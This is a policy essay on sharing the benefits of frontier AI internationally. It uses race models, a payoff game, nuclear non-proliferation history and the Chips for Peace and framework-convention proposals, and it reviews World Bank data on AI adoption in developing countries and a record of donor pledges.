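Brazil, for instance, might receive subsidised computing time and help adapting models to Portuguese. In return, it could require tests of any frontier model trained on its territory, let inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres, and turn away developers trying to escape another country's rules. Frontier states would gain because a reckless developer would have fewer places to go.

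The United States and China could also make a version of this bargain with each other, agreeing that whichever builds the most powerful AI will share the gains. The purpose would be to make losing the race bearable, and neither country would know in advance whether it would give or receive.

### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a number μ. The team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

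A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But with *n* equal teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

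| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

Benefit sharing reduces enmity in this model. If the loser receives 30 from a prize of 100, the winner keeps 70, so losing is worth 30/70, or about 0.43, times as much as winning. Enmity falls from 1 to 0.57, and the chance of disaster with two teams falls from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent. This assumes that the teams are rivals only over the prize and that both fully trust the promise to share it. A government that fears domination by its rival would be less reassured by a share of the prize.

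Less intuitively, information also makes the race in this model more dangerous. If two wholly hostile teams learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. This result is a poor argument against agreements that rely on inspections, because the teams in the model race only once. States that deal with each other for years can use information to detect and punish cheating.

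### A share large enough to make care worthwhile

A simpler game shows how large a share might have to be. Two equal states compete for a prize of 100, and the winner gives *b* of it to the loser. Each state chooses to be careful or fast.

- If both are careful, they have even odds and cause no disaster. Each expects 50, whatever the value of *b*.
- If only one is fast, there is a 20 per cent risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise the fast state wins 80 per cent of the time. It expects 0.8 × [0.8(100 − *b*) + 0.2*b*], or 64 − 0.48*b*. The careful state expects 0.8 × [0.2(100 − *b*) + 0.8*b*], or 16 + 0.48*b*.
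- If both are fast, they have even odds and a 40 per cent risk of disaster, so each expects 0.6 × 50, or 30.

| | Loser receives nothing | Loser receives 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One fast, one careful | 64 for the fast state, 16 for the careful one | 44.8 for the fast state, 35.2 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 30 each | 30 each |

Without sharing, each state does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It expects 64 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 30 instead of 16 against a fast one. Both therefore go fast and expect 30, although each would expect 50 if both were careful.

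A state does better by being careful when 50 > 64 − 0.48*b* if its rival is careful, and when 16 + 0.48*b* > 30 if its rival is fast. Both conditions reduce to 0.48*b* > 14, so once *b* exceeds about 29, being careful is each state's best choice whatever its rival does.

That is a lot to promise a rival. By comparison, the company in the Windfall Clause's worked example would owe just under a tenth of its profit, and none of that would be reserved for a competitor. The promise must be even larger if the states doubt it will be kept. If both think a promise of 40 has only a 70 per cent chance of being kept, it is worth 28 on average, and both go fast again.

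The threshold also depends on how much speed helps. If a fast state beat a careful one only 70 per cent of the time, a share of about 19 would be enough. Safety rules that delay developers only slightly would therefore reduce the share needed for a bargain and make the bargain easier to accept.

### Transfers that start a race

Sharing can also backfire. Consider a lagging state deciding whether to enter a race for the same prize of 100. Entering costs 15 and creates a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If there is no disaster, the state has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Its expected payoff from entering is 0.8 × 0.10 × 100 − 15 = −7, so it stays out.

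A frontier state then transfers technology that raises the lagging state's chance of winning to 25 per cent, so entering is now worth 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 − 15, or 5. The transfer was meant to promote cooperation, but it has created a new competitor and a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

The frontier state could offer the lagging state 20 from the prize on condition that it stays out. If *p* is the probability that the frontier state keeps its word, the offer is worth 20*p*, which exceeds the value of entering, 5, only when *p* is above 25 per cent. More generous technology transfers raise this threshold quickly. If the technology gave the lagging state a 40 per cent chance of winning, entering would be worth 17, and the lagging state would accept the offer only if it thought the frontier state was more than 85 per cent likely to keep its promise.

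The problem arises only with transfers that help a country build frontier AI. A tool for diagnosing crop disease, for example, would not change the lagging state's 10 per cent chance of winning.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines how the size of the gap affects the danger. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely. The model assumes that each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

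The most dangerous laggard is close enough to win by cutting corners but too far behind to win safely. A state further behind has little to gain from using risky technology, so it waits, while a state that has caught up can compete with a version it understands fairly well. If the laggard in between is very hostile, it uses the risky technology, and the leader may also rush to finish before the laggard causes an accident. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

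A technology transfer could therefore make the world more dangerous by moving a hostile country from the hopeless position to the frustrated one. Either a larger transfer or none at all might be safer than a small one. A government would have trouble telling which case it faced, since it would need to know its rival's ability and intentions quite precisely. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing hostility could work better than widening or narrowing the gap. In their model, greater hostility never makes the race safer.

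Sharing safety research has a similar complication. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent, and hold back if the risk is above about 20 per cent. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would make each deployment safer but cause so many more deployments that the total danger would rise. Further improvements would reduce the total danger, because the states would already be deploying everything they can.

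### A deal that keeps the gap constant

In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) directly model the exchange of access for restraint. A leading state and a lagging state can both pay for research. Each discovery brings a modest benefit and might be the breakthrough to "transformative" AI, which ends the race. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states.

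Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, until the leader reaches the breakthrough. The laggard's technology keeps improving but never gets closer to the leader's, so these transfers, unlike the one in the example above, don't raise the laggard's chance of winning. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

The deal works only for some gaps between the leader and the laggard. In one numerical example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race. At two discoveries behind, both sides accept the deal. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because the laggard no longer threatens it. A leader that reasons this way would make an offer to a close competitor but not to a country like Malawi. Frontier states would need some other reason to include the poorest countries, such as fairness or the danger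 that an unregulated developer might move there.

Stafford and Trager also explain why an offer of technology can be more credible than an offer of money. A laggard that accepts cash and stops its research falls further behind every year. Eventually it couldn't catch up, and the leader could stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to deliver. However, money does work in some versions of the model, including a few in which technology also works.

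The deal can still work with imperfect monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but it may decide that a small chance of winning isn't worth the cost and the risk of an accident that reveals the work. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two sides agree on a fixed schedule of transfers instead. These results show that a deal without full inspections is possible under some assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for the United States and China.

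The end of the deal is unattractive for the laggard, which gives up any chance of reaching the breakthrough first while the leader keeps the final discovery. Until then, the laggard can enforce the leader's promises by threatening to resume racing, but that threat disappears when it would be most useful.

### What happened with nuclear technology

Dwight Eisenhower offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have given an international body control of the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected that plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports the explanation that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

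The Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a set of restrictions. By the end of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. Some had bargaining power because they were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers badly wanted their signatures.

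They won two changes. Under Article III, inspections must not hamper a country's economic or technological development. Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. The General Assembly approved the revised text in June 1968. The nuclear powers also promised to work towards giving up their own weapons, but set no date.

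In 1963 John F. Kennedy warned of a large increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager partly credit the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, military alliances also reduced demand for nuclear weapons, and countries that never wanted them were presumably the most willing to sign.

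The evidence on civilian nuclear help is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one of those studies also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. Swango, a sceptic, points out that the United States made no firm commitment to help countries that renounced nuclear weapons and did help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential in persuading countries to accept the treaty's text, whatever the United States privately intended.

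India's nuclear explosion in 1974 showed the risk of unconditional help. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, which persuaded some countries to do so. These strict conditions came about twenty years after Eisenhower's offer, and AI suppliers may not have that long to learn from a mistake.

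The comparison between nuclear technology and AI fails in several ways. Nuclear material is physical and radioactive, whereas chips are harder to detect and a thief can copy model weights without removing the original. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead in AI. After Hiroshima, governments agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and they have no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI.

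The most serious difference between AI and nuclear technology for such a bargain is that AI has so many ordinary uses. A supplier can help a country generate nuclear power while guarding the most sensitive steps towards a bomb. A supplier of AI chips has to control how people use them rather than what it ships.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it can show what won't work. For example, the Baruch Plan's failure suggests that a country behind in AI will reject rules that would keep it behind. The review also includes Baker's more hopeful argument that inspectors could bring the problem down to a level of difficulty they have handled before, if they focus on chips and governments prepare the methods early.

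### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts Eisenhower's idea to AI. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group of countries that make three commitments:

- regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes
- share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little
- stop countries outside the group from undermining the first two commitments, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing

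Benefit sharing compensates members for the cost of regulation, and the controls stop a country from attracting developers by not regulating them. The group could enforce its terms by cutting off a violator's access to frontier hardware and software, because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, governments would agree on standards and put them into national law, since O'Keefe doesn't expect them to let an international body regulate their companies. The organisation's experts could inspect members, members could review one another, and powerful governments could use intelligence and diplomacy to find violations. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already uses mutual reviews.

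The plan asks recipient countries to take the lead in choosing among subsidised models, computing capacity, training and cash. This is sensible because a country with a weak power supply needs a different package from one that already has data centres. But O'Keefe also warns against giving a country chips and model weights that it could keep after leaving the agreement. Under that limit, recipients couldn't choose the benefits that would make them most independent.

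Verification is the least developed part. Engineers have proposed chips that could prove how their owner used them without revealing the owner's secrets, but O'Keefe says nobody knows how well these would resist a determined government. Countries might also regulate private companies faithfully but exempt their own military projects. That would repeat the security exceptions in existing laws and leave some of the most dangerous systems unregulated.

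The United States has since adopted only part of this plan. It has expanded its chip controls and offers packages of American technology to countries it favours, but it sells these packages, and its conditions concern security and China more than the buyer's own safety rules. Passing an excellent law on frontier AI would not obviously help a country get chips sooner.

### A framework convention

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by a Canadian think tank, proposes a treaty open to all countries. A framework convention sets out shared aims and principles and leaves the detailed duties to separate agreements called protocols, a method governments have used for climate change. It lets governments begin with what they can agree on, but they may sign the easy part and never finish the rest.

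The convention would have three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks, and making legitimate decisions about AI that affects everyone. Possible protocols include one on access to AI tools and another on distributing the income from AI. The proposal gives early priority to a protocol on public safety, which would sort AI systems by risk:

| Risk to global public safety | What the protocol would allow |
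|---|---|
| Negligible | Each country decides for itself |
| Manageable | Development and use under a national licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development until better safeguards exist |

Countries would have to enforce these limits on their territory and admit inspectors. The protocol could start with a core group but would eventually need to cover every country, because a single one that allowed an unacceptable system could endanger the rest.

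The joint laboratory would reduce racing by removing the competitors. It would also revive the central idea of the Baruch Plan, an international monopoly on the most dangerous work. Like that plan, it could fail because a government that thinks it is winning has little reason to hand its best systems to a laboratory it shares with its rival, though one that thinks it is losing might agree more readily if it trusts whoever runs the laboratory.

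Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments should promise redistribution before the gains arrive, while nobody knows exactly who will pay. The two-state game supports this, since equal competitors both prefer a world in which they share the gains and take care. But the bargain could be weaker if the safety protocol comes first, because a country such as Kenya would accept inspections now and wait for an income agreement that might never come.

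According to the proposal, prioritizing safety doesn't make the other protocols secondary, and governments can negotiate several at once. Developing countries could insist on a firmer guarantee, such as having the safety protocol take effect only when the access protocol does, or having each round of inspections follow a delivery of computing time. Either rule would delay protection against a catastrophe that would harm Kenya too, so its government would have to judge how much delay the extra bargaining power was worth.

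### The bargain from the recipient's side

A frontier state that trades AI access for safety commitments wants to be able to withdraw access if the recipient breaks them. Cloud accounts suit it because they can be closed. The recipient, however, worries that the supplier will close the account after an election or during a trade dispute. Anthropic's foreign customers saw in June 2026 how quickly this can happen.

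Protecting both sides of such an agreement is hard. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can hold the leader to its promises because it could start racing again. O'Keefe wants to prevent a recipient from leaving the agreement with the means to race. That would make everyone else safer, but the recipient would lose its best protection against a broken promise.

A guarantee of access would help if someone other than the supplier decided when it could lapse. An independent panel could hear a complaint before any cut-off, except in emergencies. The supplier could also pay for a year of computing time in advance and leave it with a neutral operator. These measures would make a breach slower, more public and more expensive, though they would not stop a frontier state determined to break the agreement.

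Ukraine's experience shows that security assurances without enforcement can fail. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain gave assurances about its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2022. A government deciding whether to abandon an AI programme in exchange for foreign assurances will probably remember this.

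Inspections may also be one-sided. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept them. A similar AI agreement would let foreign inspectors count chips in Nairobi but not enter the laboratories in California, where an accident is more likely. Recipients could ask for inspections of those laboratories in return for their own commitments. They also need to check that the supplier is delivering what it promised, rather than an older model under a new name.

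Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful government could use benefit sharing to press a weaker one into policies against its interests. The seriousness of this risk depends on the conditions attached to the benefits. Requiring a country to test dangerous models protects the whole world, but requiring it to reject Chinese equipment or vote a certain way at the UN mostly serves the supplier. An agreement could list the permitted conditions so that a supplier can't add political ones later.

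Countries that both powers want as partners can demand better terms. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls them technological swing states and examines three. South Korea delays its commitments. Singapore cooperates with different partners on different subjects, and offers audits and certificates that several sides can trust. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. In 2023, for example, it used its G20 presidency to move the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

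South Korea's experience shows both the value of this position and its weakness. The country is the world's second-largest producer of semiconductors, and in 2024 it sent more than half of its chip exports to China. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, Samsung and SK Hynix obtained waivers that let them keep supplying their Chinese factories. South Korea also won a place in the most favoured tier of Joe Biden's short-lived chip rule. But in mid-2025 Donald Trump's administration signalled that it might withdraw the waivers. The South Korean government has since planned a 100 trillion won fund to help pay for the country's own AI models.

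American analysts see the same bargaining position from the other side. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage to "cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025) wanted to continue partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute. It also proposed giving countries useful applications so that they would want less frontier compute of their own. A recipient might be happy with that exchange, but it should understand that the applications are partly a substitute for independence.

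Competition between suppliers gives recipients better terms and makes safety conditions harder to impose. If the United States asks Indonesia to regulate frontier AI in return for access and China asks for nothing, Indonesia can take the Chinese offer. Open-weight models also weaken safety conditions, because a country that refuses them all can use a model close to the frontier a few months later. Conditions will therefore work best if both frontier states impose them, or if they are attached to large amounts of compute, which can't be downloaded like model weights. Malawi has less to gain from the competition because neither power is trying very hard to win its support.

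### Does a lead bring security?

A government that expects to win the AI race may see no reason to bargain. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises the belief that a country can make itself secure by removing safety rules and racing ahead. He argues that this belief, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", assumes that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that getting ahead makes the country safer overall.

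Abiri's main evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Nuclear history partly supports him. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, and Ord, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, concludes that even the project's level of security would leave a leading AI team little time to work on safety before its rivals caught up.

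But test scores can make a gap look smaller than it is, especially when the best systems are close to the maximum score. The American lead in compute is much larger, and chips don't spread as easily as software. A lead of a few months could also become more valuable if AI systems start to speed up AI research, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues take seriously as a possibility. Abiri argues convincingly that particular models lose their advantage quickly, but less convincingly that every kind of lead does.

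He argues that clear regulation reduces uncertainty for companies and investors. He compares AI with the car industry, crediting environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. This overstates the standards' role, since both companies also needed better batteries and substantial government support. He also cites a review that found environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. If AI is similar, safety rules would reduce a country's lead only slightly, which is enough for his argument even if the rules don't speed up development.

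The case for keeping a lead is stronger than the case for deregulation. JD Vance warned at the Paris summit that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and a lead could limit their ability to threaten others. A lead also gives a country something to offer. O'Keefe's plan depends on the United States and its allies controlling technology that other countries need. Exclusion from the group would be almost no threat if China could supply everyone with equally good chips.

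The race models provide another argument for a lead, which is that a team comfortably ahead can stop and test without losing the race. When teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know one another's capabilities, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.25 allows a safety level of 50 per cent, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. Stafford and colleagues also find that the danger is often lowest when the laggard is too far behind to win even by skimping on safety.

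This supports export controls better than it supports deregulation. Controls may widen the gap without making the leader's own systems less safe, although they can also make a rival more hostile, which raises the danger in all of these models. A government that drops safety tests to get ahead takes the risk now and hopes to be more careful later. But being more careful would mean slowing down while its rival is still trying to catch up, and the fear of losing that led it to drop the tests will also discourage it from slowing down.

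## Who has gained access and which pledges were kept

Governments that sell, trade or give away access to AI need a way to tell whether access has changed. The usual measures are the number of people and firms using AI, the location of compute, how well models work in a language, investment, and changes in income or productivity. A country can do well on one measure and badly on another. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) provides the fullest comparison so far, using website traffic, a new survey of firms, and field studies.

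### People and firms

By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT. The share was 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries.

Researchers estimated these shares from website traffic by counting internet addresses or devices, so someone with a laptop and a phone may count twice. This probably inflates the figure for rich countries. The data also greatly undercount traffic from China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure, and they cover only one chatbot, 20 months ago. However, the shares leave out everyone who is offline, which understates the gap between rich and poor countries. In a low-income country where 37 per cent of people use the internet, 0.7 per cent of internet users is roughly one person in 400.

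Most people who used four leading chatbots in 2025 lived in poorer countries, according to the World Bank, but so do about 6.8 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. If users were split evenly between poorer and high-income countries, a person in a high-income country would still be about five times as likely to use one of the chatbots.

The newest data on firms come from a 2026 World Bank survey of 3,813 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. About 40 per cent of the firms in Kenya and Nigeria had started using some form of AI by 2025, up from less than 5 per cent in 2022. That is about the same as in the United States, so the gap has closed on this measure, but there is still a gap in the answers to more specific questions.

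| Share of firms using the technology, 2026 | United States | Average of six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, all firms | 34% | 20% |
| Chatbots, firms with 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| Agents or automated processes, all firms | 24% | 10% |
| Agents or automated processes, firms with 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

The 40 per cent includes any firm that has ever tried any kind of AI, whereas the table covers recent use of particular tools. The averages weight each country equally, so Jordan counts as much as India.

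The survey also leaves out most of the people a distribution policy is meant to reach. It covers only formal firms with at least five workers in manufacturing, construction and services, so it excludes farms and street traders. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 per cent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people. None of the six developing countries in the survey is low-income.

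Differences in the kind of work people do explain only a small part of the gap. A chatbot is more useful to an accountant than to a bricklayer, and the share of jobs suited to generative AI is about three times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. But ChatGPT use among internet users is about 36 times higher.

### Compute, languages and investment

Researchers can map data centres fairly easily, but location doesn't show who controls them. Developing countries now receive about 40 per cent of new foreign investment projects in data centres, and Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients of such investment in 2025. A data centre in Malaysia counts as Malaysian compute even if an American company owns it and rents most of it to customers elsewhere. A count of projects also ignores their size. For a Malaysian university, more useful figures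 would be the hours of computing time that local users can book and the price.

Testers usually measure a model's language performance by asking it the same questions in several languages. This catches poor translation but can miss fluent advice that is wrong for local conditions. The World Bank describes a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because its developers had trained it on data from rich countries. A model could make the same mistake even if it passed a test of written Hausa. A British system for identifying likely COVID-19 patients did much worse on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. Language scores also don't measure how many speakers can afford the model.

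According to the World Bank, the United States has produced 62 per cent of all notable AI models and attracts more than 73 per cent of funding for AI start-ups. The 2026 report classifies about 3,600 start-ups in developing countries. Most adapt existing technology for other businesses, and fewer than 1 per cent work on the underlying models. That may be a good use of their money, but it means that most of them depend on a supplier, often a foreign one, for the most expensive part of their product.

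Income and productivity come closest to what people want from AI, but AI's effect on them is the hardest to measure, because a firm that uses AI and grows might have grown without it. Researchers can isolate a tool's effect by giving it to some people at random and comparing them with the rest, but such trials cover single tools and rarely last long enough to show what happens to wages.

### How wide use can coexist with concentrated profits

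Suppose 100,000 shops in Kenya each pay $10 a month for an AI assistant that raises their monthly earnings by $25. A Kenyan start-up sells the assistant and passes on $6 of every $10 to the American company whose model it uses. Each month the shopkeepers together gain $1.5 million after the fee, the start-up keeps $400,000 and the American company receives $600,000.

Everyone in this example gains, and Kenya would score well on adoption. But the income from the model is concentrated in the American company. If it has similar customers in 100 countries, it collects $60 million a month, while each local start-up collects $400,000 and the benefits of use are spread among millions of shops.

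If several companies offered equally good models, competition would lower the $6, and the shopkeepers or the start-up would keep the difference. Open-weight models have this effect because anyone with compute can offer them. People who help to build the models may also earn very little. In 2023, some Kenyan workers who labelled data for frontier models earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

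Adoption figures alone can't show whether the benefits of AI are shared fairly. A government may report the number of users accurately while most of the income goes abroad. Critics who cite only the profits may also overlook real gains to shopkeepers.

### Catching up and falling behind

AI has spread to poorer countries faster than earlier technologies. The rest of the world had 3 per cent of its people online six years after high-income countries did. The delay for ChatGPT was five months.

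The best evidence that AI can help poorer countries catch up comes from services short of skilled staff. In Ghana, pupils used a mathematics tutor called Rori by text message for two half-hour sessions a week. Over eight months they gained nearly an extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. In Bangladesh, AI that reads medical images let clinics screen almost 40 per cent more patients a day for a complication of diabetes. AI weather forecasts saved some farmers in the Indian state of Telangana up to $560 each.

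These results come from individual projects, and people are more likely to hear about the successful ones. The World Bank notes that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Other shortages can also cancel a gain. For example, a better forecast helps a farmer less if the farmer cannot borrow money for seed.

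AI can also widen gaps inside a country. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while weaker ones did worse. Owners of the stronger businesses questioned the adviser until they got suggestions that fitted their business, but the others tended to follow generic advice even when it was unsuitable.

At current rates of adoption, economists expect economy-wide productivity gains from AI to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. About two-thirds of that gap comes from differences in how widely the two groups have adopted AI. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain) during the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing economies.

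Developing economies would still grow faster, but their advantage would shrink from 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points. They would then take about 55 years to double in size relative to advanced economies, instead of about 25. So AI could make everybody richer but delay catching up by a generation. The estimates are very uncertain, and in the least optimistic scenario advanced economies grow by only 1.3 per cent, hardly more than without AI. The average for developing economies also includes China and India, so it is a poor guide to growth in countries such as Malawi.

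The evidence on how AI affects jobs in poorer countries is mixed. Generative AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. But the exposed jobs, such as those in call centres and software, are among the better-paid ones that poorer countries have created. One large freelance platform reported that work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025. Other studies found that AI increased outsourcing or had no measurable effect on it.

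It is too early to say, as an article from United Nations University argues, that AI is moving the advantage in trade from labour and manufacturing to data and infrastructure, perhaps irreversibly. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of exports of the goods that AI depends on, as defined by the World Trade Organization, such as electronics. However, most of this trade comes from a few countries, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia. A country that exports no electronics has less to fall back on if its call centres close.

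### Adoption or industrial policy

A government with limited money has to choose between helping people use AI and helping companies build it. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published by the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) favours helping people use it. Many developing countries already have high public debt, and governments often do a poor job of measuring the full budgetary cost of AI industrial policy. Grigorian thinks developing countries can still gain from AI by improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use the technology productively.

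Five American companies were expected to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. DT Next's *Two speed AI* reports that wages and debt service take up to 80 per cent of public spending in many developing economies, and that few of the technology parks in Africa and Asia have produced meaningful results. The credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that AI's upfront costs could force governments with weak finances to choose between taking on more fiscal risk now and delaying adoption, according to Fortune (2026). In Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026), the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit.

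Others argue that a country that only adopts AI will remain dependent on its suppliers. *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* calls for policy to go beyond "passive adoption", because a few companies control the compute, data and cloud services that new firms need. In China Daily's *AI can speed up development of Global South* (2026), two Chinese scholars agree that poorer countries can adapt existing tools cheaply, but warn that governments without their own AI policies and rules risk long-term dependence on foreign suppliers and a weaker domestic industry. They also want more local computing centres, which Chinese companies would presumably like to equip. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, had already concluded in *Preparing to seize artificial intelligence opportunities with strategic national policies* (2025) that most developing countries need industrial and innovation policies.

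Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, gives an economic reason to consider who owns AI-driven machines as well as who uses AI. If these machines eventually do most valuable work, their owners will receive most of the income, so poor countries should help their firms acquire them. Proenca doesn't predict that this will happen, and the advice is much less urgent if AI mainly assists human workers.

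The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hardly anyone advises Malawi to train a frontier model, and the World Bank says that importing tools is not enough. It recommends adapting them to local languages and needs, and combining open models with computing centres that several countries share. This requires some public money, but far less than training a frontier model.

They still disagree about how long cheap access will last. Dependence does little harm if a country can always download a good model or change supplier, and there are signs that it can. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, finds that China, India and the Gulf states are giving poorer countries new choices, and Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes African developers choosing models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency. But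 the World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

A poor country can protect itself against losing access fairly cheaply. It can require its hospitals' software to work with more than one model, keep its own copies of important data and open models, and pay for datasets in its own languages. These measures are compatible with Grigorian's advice. A national data centre is harder to justify because it would still depend on foreign chips and might go unused.

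### The record of the pledges

Rich countries could pay for some of this, but the World Bank points out that no established global institution redistributes income between countries on a large scale, the way governments do among their own citizens. Poorer countries therefore rely on pledges, and each donor largely decides what to publish about its own pledges.

The table covers the best-known pledges as of early December 2026. "None found" means there is no readily available public record that the donor delivered, though it may have done so.

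| Pledge | Promised | Funded | Delivered | Independently checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and partners, AI for Development, November 2023 | £80 million; at least 8 African university laboratories; help with AI rules for at least 10 countries | Britain announced £38 million of it | Laboratories and language projects; no full count against the targets found | None found |
| US-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, September 2024 | More than $100 million from eight companies for access to models, computing credits, training and local data | By each company; no pooled fund found | No combined record found | None found |
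| China, September 2024 | Ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025 | No budget found | Some workshops; no count against the ten found | None found |
| China, July 2026 | 5,000 training places in five years; a weather-warning system for 30 countries | No budget found | Too early to judge; no record found | None found |
| UN proposal for a global AI fund, 2024, with a target set in 2026 | $3 billion for skills, data and compute | No contributions found | Nothing found | Nothing to check |
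| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | A voluntary charter on spreading AI; a platform for sharing compute, data and models; usage data and multilingual tests from companies | No common budget found | No record found of computing time supplied to other countries | None found |

The British pledge is the easiest to assess because it set targets of eight laboratories and ten countries, which anyone with a list of them could check. Britain's foreign ministry publishes yearly reviews of its aid programmes, but it writes them itself. The money is also less secure than in 2023, because the United States, one of the partners, has since dismantled its aid agency, and the British government announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027.

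The large sum pledged through the American partnership can be hard to trace. Antony Blinken, then the secretary of state, announced the partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies could contribute in kind, and a company can value computing credits at their normal price even though they cost it less to supply. Unused credits also expire. Some of the help might have been given anyway, since several of these companies already ran training programmes abroad. Joe Biden's administration left office four months after the launch, and Donald Trump's has focused on selling American AI instead.

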